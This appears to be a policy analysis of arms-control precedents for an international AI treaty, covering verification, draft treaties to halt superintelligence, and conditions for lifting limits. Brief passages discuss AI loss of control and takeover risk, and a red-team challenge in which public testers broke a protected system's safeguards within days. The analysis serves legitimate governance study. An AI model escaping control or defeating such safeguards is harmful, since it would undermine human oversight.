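The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, gives nobody the right to inspect. The Soviet Union was one of its three depositaries, yet it ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A party that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the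 draft.

The INF Treaty ended after an open dispute. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. On-site inspections had stopped in 2001, as the treaty provided, so the United States relied on its own intelligence. When it could not make Russia give up the missile, it announced its withdrawal in February 2019. The treaty lapsed on 2 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

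New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each from 2018 until it expired in February 2026, and no treaty replaced it. It had largely stopped working before then. Inspections ended in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

Baker is more favourable about verification itself, finding that the strongest widely used system for each type of treaty has had no known major failure and detected the few known attempts at a serious breach. This record is encouraging, but it would not include violations that nobody has discovered. Iraq evaded a weaker system that the IAEA later improved. In North Korea and in the dispute over the INF Treaty, the evidence arrived in time, but other states still failed to stop the violation.

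### Eighty years of agreements in one database

The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of arms control agreements. In April 2026 it invited about 60 professionals, researchers and students to study the data for two days, so their results are preliminary.

The broadest analysis, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. It sorts them by whether someone verifies compliance, the parties only report on themselves, they can only consult one another, or there is no oversight. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

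The fall is striking, but "independent" has a loose meaning here. The examples include INF, whose parties inspected each other, and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s, which relied on satellites. Counting new agreements also leaves out old ones that still work. Because the IAEA's safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention remain in force, states had less need to negotiate similar agreements. The losses since 2019 are better evidence of decline, because they ended checks on the two largest nuclear arsenals.

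Other participants chose narrower samples. Schwab, who studied what triggers an inspection or other response, included only nuclear, chemical or biological weapons agreements since 1963 that the United States, Russia or China had signed. This sample suits a study of great powers but excludes cases such as the 1991 agreement under which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

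Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. They gave the most weight to the number of verification methods and the depth of inspectors' access. They gave less weight to whether inspections happen automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover, and less still to the independence of inspectors and provisions on satellites.

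| Agreement | Verification score |
|---|---|
| START | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, though the Biological Weapons Convention is a clear exception. Wan, Miars and colleagues think politics explains the scores better than danger does. Washington and Moscow each wanted to inspect the other and could offer equal access in return, and such an exchange is harder to arrange among many unequal states. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. The scores also measure what a treaty allows, not whether it lasts. Three of the top four have expired or collapsed, and the United States left the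 other, the Iran deal, in 2018.

The number of parties also affects who inspects. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that in two-party treaties, the parties did the inspecting themselves in 95% of cases. In treaties with more parties, an international institution supplied the inspectors in 47% of cases. Such inspectors are harder to dismiss as biased, and they use cameras and other remote monitoring far more often. Some treaties let one party demand a "challenge inspection" of another, but states tend not to use this right when a great power protects the suspect.

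## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Nuclear treaties worked best when states could count a weapon, observe it from outside and agree that it was dangerous. Whether they are a model for AI depends on how many of these conditions hold for frontier AI. Researchers often make the comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on subjects from wartime secrecy to deterrence and international inspection.

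| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Effect on agreement about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, in amounts that hardly change | Advanced chips, but fewer each year for the same capability | Easier now, harder later |
| Visible facilities | Silos, reactors and enrichment plants | Large data centres, which look the same whatever they are running | Harder |
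| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | Uses in almost every industry | Harder |
| Ownership | Governments own the weapons | Private companies own most leading models | Mixed |
| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who has the weights can copy them | Harder |
| Speed of change | Designs from the 1940s still matter | The record changes hands within months | Harder |
| Agreement on the danger | Clear since Hiroshima | Experts and governments disagree | Harder |
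| Harm nobody intended | Possible, but someone normally has to decide to fire | A system can cause harm that nobody ordered | Easier, if governments believe in the risk |

### Chips and uranium

Nuclear export controls work because most countries can't easily get the material elsewhere. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues that AI has no equivalent input. Smugglers already get advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms can replace some of the hardware. But Baker points out that advanced chip production is more concentrated than uranium mining and processing.

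Both are right, but the advantage Baker describes may not last. The compute needed for a given AI capability may fall by a factor of three each year. If the amount of uranium-235 that might make a bomb fell at that rate, it would drop from 25 kg to about 100 grams in five years, and inspectors would have to search for far smaller thefts at far more sites. Control over chips is therefore a temporary measure, unlike control over uranium, which has worked for decades.

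Inspectors can easily find a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, but they have trouble telling what it is doing. Centrifuges release particles that inspectors can detect when they enrich uranium to weapons grade, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to check what software a computer was running. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the same cluster of chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who examined the cluster closely enough to rule out a forbidden training run could learn about all of these uses.

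### Can states cap a general-purpose technology?

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. (By their own account, Claude 4.7 wrote most of the section containing this phrase, and they edited it.) A missile is a weapon whatever its owner intends, but the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, and an inspector taking inventory would see no difference. Instead of arms control, they want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise.

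This is a good argument against counting models, or against a treaty that allows some uses and forbids others. It is weaker against a limit on very large training runs, which take thousands of chips and happen before anyone uses the model. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time can't be inspected or capped either. Yet their policy would require governments to track chips, including those already sold, and to police cloud companies. Records good enough to enforce that policy could also support a treaty. Without such records, denying China chips will fail too, and Dodge and Hochberg admit that today's controls leak. Still, a treaty would be harder to enforce, because export controls succeed if they merely slow China down, while a treaty's inspectors would have to find a hidden cluster on Chinese soil.

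Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but the line between civil and military work is sharper than it is for AI. Power stations can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, and an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) says that AI has no comparable line. The nuclear line is still incomplete, because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. The IAEA inspects civilian plants for this reason, so dual use alone doesn't rule out a treaty. The bigger difference is that states would give up far more by capping AI. Nuclear power provides less than 10% of the world's energy, according to Horowitz and Kahn. AI may become important to every industry.

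Dodge and Hochberg also expect that China would sign a treaty and cheat, while American courts would make the United States comply. They cite Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme supports their view, but the missile treaties that allowed inspections don't. Baker finds that Washington mostly confirmed Soviet and Russian compliance with INF, START and New START, apart from the missile dispute that ended the INF Treaty. This suggests that adversaries cheat less when each can see what the other is doing, but it doesn't show that the United States and China could see enough of each other's AI work to detect cheating.

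### Copies, companies and speed

Inspectors can watch a state destroy a missile, but they cannot confirm that a company has deleted every copy of a model. An AI treaty therefore has to stop forbidden training runs before they start or while they are under way. Daley notes that inspectors who discover a run after the developer has trained and copied the model can provide information, but too late for it to serve as a warning.

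Copying also complicates the bargain behind the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states give up weapons and gain access to peaceful technology. Dodge and Hochberg warn that such sharing can spread the capability it is meant to contain. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. AI developers could share the benefits more safely by letting foreign users run models on the developers' computers, without handing over the weights. But governments may not want to depend on a service that a rival can switch off.

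Private ownership makes agreement harder in some ways, because companies have trade secrets and profits to protect. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024), a paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, observes that governments built and guarded nuclear weapons, while companies lead AI development. The experts who advise on AI safety also have closer commercial ties than nuclear scientists did.

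Nuclear inspectors have dealt with similar worries at private power plants. Baker reports that states without nuclear weapons feared industrial espionage and a commercial disadvantage. To reassure them, the nuclear-weapon states volunteered to accept safeguards on their commercial plants. In 1998 the IAEA said it knew of no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970, though this is the agency's own account. A government may also find it easier to restrain a company than to give up its own weapons. That advantage will shrink if the government's armed forces come to depend on the company's models.

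Speed is a more serious problem. McNamara counts about 25 years from the first nuclear weapons to a working non-proliferation treaty. Seismologists and other experts spent two decades on the monitoring system for the later ban on all nuclear tests, according to Daley. If an AI treaty took as long, the technology it regulated might no longer be in use.

### Fear of the same danger

States negotiated nuclear treaties after seeing what the bomb had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. AI has caused no comparable disaster, and McNamara adds that governments would first have to agree on which of its many dangers to address.

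Horowitz and Kahn also argue that there is no obvious place to draw a line for AI, because its value rises gradually with its performance, while even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position. But START's limit of 6,000 warheads was also arbitrary, and it worked because both sides could check it, so the lack of an obvious line matters less than it seems.

Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might be an exception if it gave whoever built it first a lasting advantage. The line would then be clearer, but the leading state would have less reason to stop at it. Some nuclear treaties depended on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. Daley doubts that a race for a permanent lead gives states any similar reason for restraint.

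The danger of losing control of AI could provide one, because an uncontrolled system might harm the country that built it as well as its rivals. Suppose two states are in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if neither is, and a state that is reckless alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. Suppose also that each reckless state has an independent 12% chance of losing control, and that if either does, both get −6.

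- **If the rival is careful,** recklessness is worth 0.88 × 4 − 0.12 × 6 = 2.8, which is less than the 3 from being careful.
- **If the rival is reckless,** recklessness is worth −0.58 and caution −0.72.

Each state now wants to be careful as long as the other is. This is an assurance game, so good information about the rival may be enough to keep both careful. If the chance of losing control is below 10%, the states are still in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above about 14%, each state does better by being careful whatever its rival does.

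The numbers are invented, but they show how much the decision to race depends on what governments believe about the risk. Two governments that both put the chance of losing control at 1% will race even if the true figure is 20%. Better evidence about loss of control could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspection. A treaty also can't fully prevent unintended harm, because a party could obey every rule and still lose control of a permitted model.

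### Borrowing the method without the strategy

Hatz argues that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ. It gives researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems, shows them which policies have failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Researchers also learn something when they find that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. That is a good defence of the research, but a government deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know that the treaty's particular methods would work.

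Baker makes the best case that inspectors could check compliance with AI rules. He considers rules on training that uses large numbers of specialised chips, where the main obstacles to inspection are secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedents. With enough preparation, he argues, none of these would be worse than a problem nuclear inspectors have already overcome. For instance, Washington and Moscow told each other where their missile bases were, so states might also disclose where their data centres are. Under New START, soft covers let inspectors count the warheads on a missile without seeing their design. Every strong nuclear inspection system also grew out of a weaker one.

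Baker's optimism depends on a secure, private and affordable way to check how chips are used, which nobody had finished developing when he wrote. His conclusion also doesn't cover advances that need few chips.

Daley, who calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", points out that the obstacles might be manageable separately but could together prevent an agreement. A state that fears spying will restrict inspectors' access. Less access leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the treaty in the other country will use that doubt to demand stricter inspections, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI tools don't necessarily help, since they can extract more secrets from the same data.

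The nuclear test talks stalled over inspections in much the same way, until the negotiators dropped underground tests from the treaty. AI negotiators could also limit a treaty to what they can check, at the risk of leaving out what matters most.

Shaw and colleagues think the timing of restraints matters more than the treaty model they follow. They agree that AI "fits poorly" with treaties that limit things states can define and monitor, so they want companies, governments and weapons experts to agree on restraints before dangerous uses become established. Their main concern is how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons, so their argument is not a case for capping frontier AI.

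Early agreements have a mixed record. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and a 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind soldiers. Both have largely held, but few states had to give up anything they relied on. The Baruch Plan also came early, when only one country had the bomb, and it failed. Frontier AI already has many customers and two powerful national industries behind it, so it is probably too late for an easy ban on the technology as a whole. Negotiators might have more success banning capabilities that nobody has yet.

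McNamara concludes that the nuclear comparison has some value. He recommends a Cold War idea: one power takes a small voluntary step and invites the others to match it. The American and Soviet presidents' cuts in short-range nuclear weapons in 1991 worked much like this. McNamara thinks the EU is the most likely to begin, partly because it is behind in AI. But the leading powers have little reason to respond to restraint by a power that is behind.

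In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes these as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they include no enforcement or verification. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow likewise set up a hotline nine years before they agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles.

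Existing nuclear forums are unlikely to take on the task. The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without consensus, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). Shaw and colleagues report that negotiators had already removed every mention of AI from the draft text. In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls their language "modest and non-committal".

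### Precedents outside the nuclear field

The **Montreal Protocol**, a 1987 treaty, limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosols. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the market. Member countries restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries comply. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

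An AI treaty could copy the trade rule by letting parties sell advanced chips only to one another. It could also copy the way the Protocol changes its limits. A two-thirds vote of the parties can tighten controls on a chemical the Protocol already covers, and the change binds every party without new ratification. The original text would have only halved CFC production by the end of the 1990s, but within five years the parties had agreed that richer countries would end almost all production by 1996. Parties to an AI treaty could use the same kind of vote to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve.

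However, manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals, and people who bought refrigerators hardly noticed. Under a standards treaty, a tested model is a reasonable substitute for an untested one, but a treaty that stops development leaves states with no substitute for the more powerful models they forgo. Scientists can also detect illegal CFCs in the air, whereas a forbidden training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. In 2018, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one type of CFC, and a year later they traced much of it to eastern China.

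The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the best answer to the claim that states can't control a general-purpose technology. It defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose, so a company may sell chlorine to purify water, but nobody may put it in an artillery shell. Inspectors visit private factories, and the rules are stricter for more dangerous chemicals. For dangerous chemicals with large industrial uses, a plant must declare production above 30 tonnes a year and accept inspections if it makes more than 200 tonnes. Before the pandemic, inspectors made about 240 industrial visits a year among roughly 5,000 sites.

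The chemical industry helped to design these rules and took part in trial inspections, a sensible example for AI companies to follow. But a threshold based on quantity controls chemicals better than it would control trained models, which are much easier to copy than 200 tonnes of a chemical. The Convention also doesn't reliably stop determined violators. Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and no party has ever demanded a surprise "challenge inspection" of another.

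The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, partly because of the technology it covers. Daley cites research by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares biotechnology with missile silos. A silo is easy to recognise, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of trade secrets. Disputes over biodefence and export controls also contributed to the failure of talks on inspections. A large training cluster is almost as easy to find as a silo, but a trained model is more like a fermenter. A treaty that regulated only how states used their models could therefore be as hard to verify as the ban on biological weapons.

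**Civil aviation.** Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries agree on minimum safety standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), one of the bodies Horowitz and Kahn prefer as a model. Each country certifies its own aircraft and airlines, and other countries generally accept those certificates if they meet the minimum standards. ICAO audits the national regulators rather than individual aircraft. It can't ground an airline, but the United States and the EU can keep out airlines from countries with poor oversight.

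An AI agreement could work similarly, with national regulators testing models and an international body checking the regulators. But one regulator's mistake can spread to countries that rely on its approval. Most countries had relied on American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, and after the second crash China grounded the plane two days before the United States did. AI regulators would need the same freedom to reject a model that another country had approved.

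Aviation is a poor model for regulating the gravest dangers from AI. Its standards draw on a century of accidents, and learning to prevent engineered pandemics in the same way would be too dangerous. The Chicago Convention exempts military aircraft and lets a country depart from a standard by notifying ICAO. Governments can also turn away unsafe aircraft at the border, which they cannot do with cyberattacks.

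### Which lessons transfer

The lessons depend on the kind of treaty states want. For common safety standards, aviation and the Chemical Weapons Convention are better models than nuclear disarmament. They show that governments can agree on minimum rules for private industry, inspect factories without exposing every secret, and restrict access to their markets as a penalty. Governments can do all of this without believing that AI is as dangerous as a nuclear bomb.

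Nuclear experience is more useful for a limit on development. Inspectors could adapt the IAEA's accounting to chips. Negotiators could set limits they can check, as they did in START, starting with a simple system and strengthening it later. The Montreal Protocol's trade rule would help with states that stay out, and its voting procedure would help with thresholds that go out of date. But states couldn't rely on destroying what they had built, or on having 25 years to negotiate. They would also lack the mutual vulnerability that made restraint acceptable in the Cold War, unless they came to fear losing control of AI more than losing the race.

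## What an AI treaty would require

An AI treaty could require its parties only to report accidents, or it could bar them from developing more powerful models. The table lists six possible treaties, from least to most restrictive.

| Treaty | What a party must do | What it gives up | Main danger it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Promptly tell other parties about serious AI accidents | Some secrecy | A failure that spreads abroad, or that another state mistakes for an attack |
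| Common testing standards | Make developers run agreed tests and add safeguards | The freedom to let its companies get ahead by testing less | Misuse and failures that tests can detect |
| Licensing by certified regulators | Forbid unlicensed models and let outsiders audit its regulator | Sole control over how strictly it regulates | Careless developers, and states that attract them with lax rules |
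| Caps on training | Stop training runs above a set size, including its own | The most powerful models it could build | Capabilities that grow faster than safety research |
| A halt | Enforce a low cap and ban research that would get around it | Most progress in general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades | Loss of control over superintelligence |
| A single international project | Leave all frontier development to a shared project | Its own frontier industry and any military lead | Races between companies and between states |

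A notification treaty is the easiest to accept because it limits nothing. In 1986, five months after Chernobyl, states adopted a convention that requires them to report nuclear accidents whose fallout could cross a border. An AI version would have to cover accidents during tests, or it would miss breaches like the one at Hugging Face. It could also require advance notice of some training runs. In an early stage of the plan by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would notify each other before very large runs. They would also exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, without revealing weights or algorithms.

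OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offers a possible basis for common testing standards. It would require developers to show they had sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor the model's behaviour. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to an essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published eight days earlier. OpenAI addressed the proposal to other developers, but states could write the same thresholds into a treaty.

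Under a licensing treaty, an international body would audit national regulators, as one does in civil aviation. An audit can show that a regulator has qualified staff and the power to block a release, but not that it judged a particular model correctly.

A cap on compute would slow development but not stop it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that models would still improve through better data and algorithms. A halt therefore has to restrict research too. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) calls for governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for "another warning shot".

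A single joint project would allow development that a halt forbids, but no party could build frontier AI by itself, even after doing so became safe. Finke thinks the project could balance progress against safety better than competing companies do. But it would need cooperation that may be unprecedented, and it could become powerful relative to any one of its members. Bernard Baruch's plan for an international atomic authority would have created a similar body.

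UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked states to agree by next year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. Almost any treaty in the table could fit that description.

### How a treaty reaches companies

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each state promises not to exceed the training limits itself and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction exceed them. To keep the second promise, it needs a domestic law. The United States has passed such laws for earlier treaties. After it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementing act in 1998, and the Commerce Department wrote rules for American companies. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol.

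If a treaty banned training runs above 10²⁴ operations, Congress would have to pass a law that forbids such runs, sets penalties and chooses an agency to enforce the ban. A developer in California that broke this law would face an American court, and the US government would have to answer to the other parties to the treaty if it let the developer continue. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would not be enough, because both apply only above 10²⁶ operations and neither bans training. The new law would also have to cover the government's own projects.

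A company in one country might hire an engineer in a second country to run chips in a third. The draft's research ban makes all three countries responsible, because it forbids each of them from allowing prohibited work to be funded, hosted or supervised. If the US government had to take over privately owned chips, the Constitution would require it to compensate the owners.

### A draft treaty to halt development

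Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty with 15 articles, and they describe many of its numbers as best guesses. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test whether an AI can do this, so the draft presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

Article IV bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and additional training above 10²³ operations on existing models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers had released the weights of many of them, so governments couldn't stop people from using these models but could stop major improvements to them. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, the developer's government would have to submit the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors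 would both have to approve the run in writing, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even above the cap.

Article V gives each party 120 days to find every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) and move it to a declared facility. The party must register the chips and update the register at least every 90 days. Companies would still own their chips but might have to move small clusters into larger data centres and use them remotely.

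The limit of 16 H100s follows from the training thresholds. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An undeclared cluster could therefore train a small model, but training a forbidden model would take impractically long. But if someone could combine 24 such clusters efficiently, they could reach 10²⁴ in about a month, so the draft counts linked clusters as one and restricts research on training across scattered sites. According to *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), an earlier version set the limit at eight H100s.

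Later articles require the parties to track new chips from the factory onwards and let the governing council cap yearly production. If inspectors can't tell what a cluster is doing, its owner must switch it off.

Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable, greatly reduce the compute they need, or improve AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work, but research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues think governments could enforce this because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and Scher called checking the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

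The ban on AI research would also raise a free speech problem in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy was constitutional. The ban would raise the same question for many more people.

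The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, which would govern the treaty by consensus and could admit other members. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions and any surprise inspection of its own territory, although both would have inspectors at declared sites and could use their own intelligence services. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Council agreed, so a country outside the Council, such as Brazil, could be bound by a change it had no vote on.

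A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then demand extra monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, Article XII would also allow any party to sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment as a last resort. That party would not need prior approval, but the Council would review the action afterwards.

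The parties promise not to retaliate against such attacks, but a state outside the treaty has made no such promise, and it might have nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues base Article XII on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. The Charter's wording refers to an armed attack, and many states would probably deny that a training run is one.

A state may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal terms they found in earlier treaties.

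*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has much of the same text but spreads power more widely.

| Subject | Draft by Scher and colleagues | Annotated public draft |
|---|---|---|
| Governing council | The United States and China at first, by consensus | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states, usually by majority |
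| Role of other parties | They can make recommendations | Each has one vote in a conference that sets policy and the budget |
| Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Both American and Chinese inspectors must approve | Approved if the agency doesn't reply within 30 days, though it can take longer by giving notice |
| Information about these runs | Goes to the United States and China | Stays with the agency unless it finds a violation |
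| Restricted research | Work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or weaken verification | Any improvement to frontier methods, and AI research outside machine learning |
| Amendments | The Council must agree | No party may object |

Under the public draft, eight members of a full council could order an inspection of the United States or China over its objection. This power would make the rules fairer to other countries but much less attractive to the two whose membership matters most.

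### Keeping the limits up to date

If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a cap of *C* operations will, after *t* years, permit a model that would have needed *C* × 3*ᵗ* operations at signing. At that rate, a fixed cap of 10²⁴ operations would, after two years, permit a model that would have needed 9 × 10²⁴ at signing. If this cap had taken effect when DeepSeek-R1 came out, a developer could have legally trained a model to match it about 15 months later.

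To keep capabilities constant, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. They would also have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters from 16 H100s to fewer than two. That much hardware would cost about $55,000 at 2025 prices and fit in a desktop workstation.

A ban on research could slow this drift. If it cut improvement to 1.5 times a year (an invented figure), the same cap would permit 2.25 times as much after two years, instead of nine times as much. But progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, cut the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at once. After another such discovery, yearly cuts to the cap might come too late. A training cap also doesn't limit the computing a model does when people use it, and some newer models perform better by computing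 for longer before they answer.

A capability threshold would not drift in this way, but it would depend on tests. Finke suggests that a treaty could restrict systems that can copy themselves without help or carry out cyberattacks at a certain level. But nobody has yet defined such capabilities in a way that developers couldn't get around.

OpenAI proposes using *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. If a model gives the *n* words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

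(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely words. A lower figure means better prediction. (Models actually predict pieces of words.)

Developers can often forecast a model's perplexity from smaller training runs, so a regulator could act before a large run finished. But perplexity depends on the text used to measure it, and a developer close to the limit would benefit if its model scored badly. Further training can also make a model more useful while worsening its perplexity. OpenAI admits that interpreting the standards will require judgement, and rival states would have to agree on whose judgement to trust.

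States can't ratify a new treaty every time the technology changes. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

National laws would have to change with the treaty's cap. If Congress wrote a cap of 10²⁴ into a statute, it would have to pass another law whenever the parties lowered the cap. Congress could instead adopt whatever cap the treaty currently set, but lawmakers would then be accepting restrictions they had not seen. One compromise would be to let the Council lower the cap to a minimum written into the treaty, and to require ratification for anything lower.

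### When the limits would end

Scher and colleagues' draft has no expiry date and sets no conditions for lifting its limits. In the accompanying discussion, they suggest keeping the limits until alignment research has had several years of success and there is a consensus that its methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. Because the Council decides by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place even if the other thought these conditions had been met.

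Finke explains that parties might disagree about when to lift the limits because they joined for different reasons. One state might join mainly to prevent engineered pandemics, while others might fear rogue AI, a breakdown of military deterrence or mass unemployment. A state worried about pandemics might be ready to lift the limits once it had better defences against disease, even if nobody had learned to control superintelligence. Parties therefore need to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as how. Finke examined earlier agreements, from START to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found none that specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end.

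The paper rates possible conditions for relaxing or ending the limits by four criteria. Accuracy, which Finke considers the most important, is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even if companies or states try to manipulate it. The other three are how much freedom the condition leaves to states, how easily they can verify it, and whether earlier treaties offer a good precedent.

| Condition | Accuracy | State freedom | Verifiability | Precedent |
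|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for ending | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| Creation of a global project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

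The medium accuracy rating for an absence of incidents seems too high. One database recorded 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so the parties would first have to decide which incidents count. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also deliberately cause an incident. Finke notes that a period without incidents under the limits is weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe.

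Progress in preparedness is the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but it is hard to write into a treaty. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful output. None of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the earlier result might have relaxed its limits too soon.

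Finke therefore recommends a five-year treaty that creates an organisation to propose the conditions. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions by the end, they could extend the treaty for two years or let it lapse. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre took to construct. A longer notice period might let a state outside the treaty catch up.

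A treaty's default outcome when states fail to agree may matter more than its list of conditions. Finke's plan lets a state that wants to resume development reject every proposal and wait for the treaty to expire. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a Council member that wants the limits to continue can instead veto any change indefinitely.

### The case against a halt

A halt would sacrifice many possible benefits. OpenAI argues for continuing to build smarter AI because AI already speeds up scientific discovery, helps find treatments for diseases and strengthens defences against cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would forgo useful capabilities, hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead. But they argue that people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and that the remaining benefits do not justify even a 10% chance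 of human extinction.

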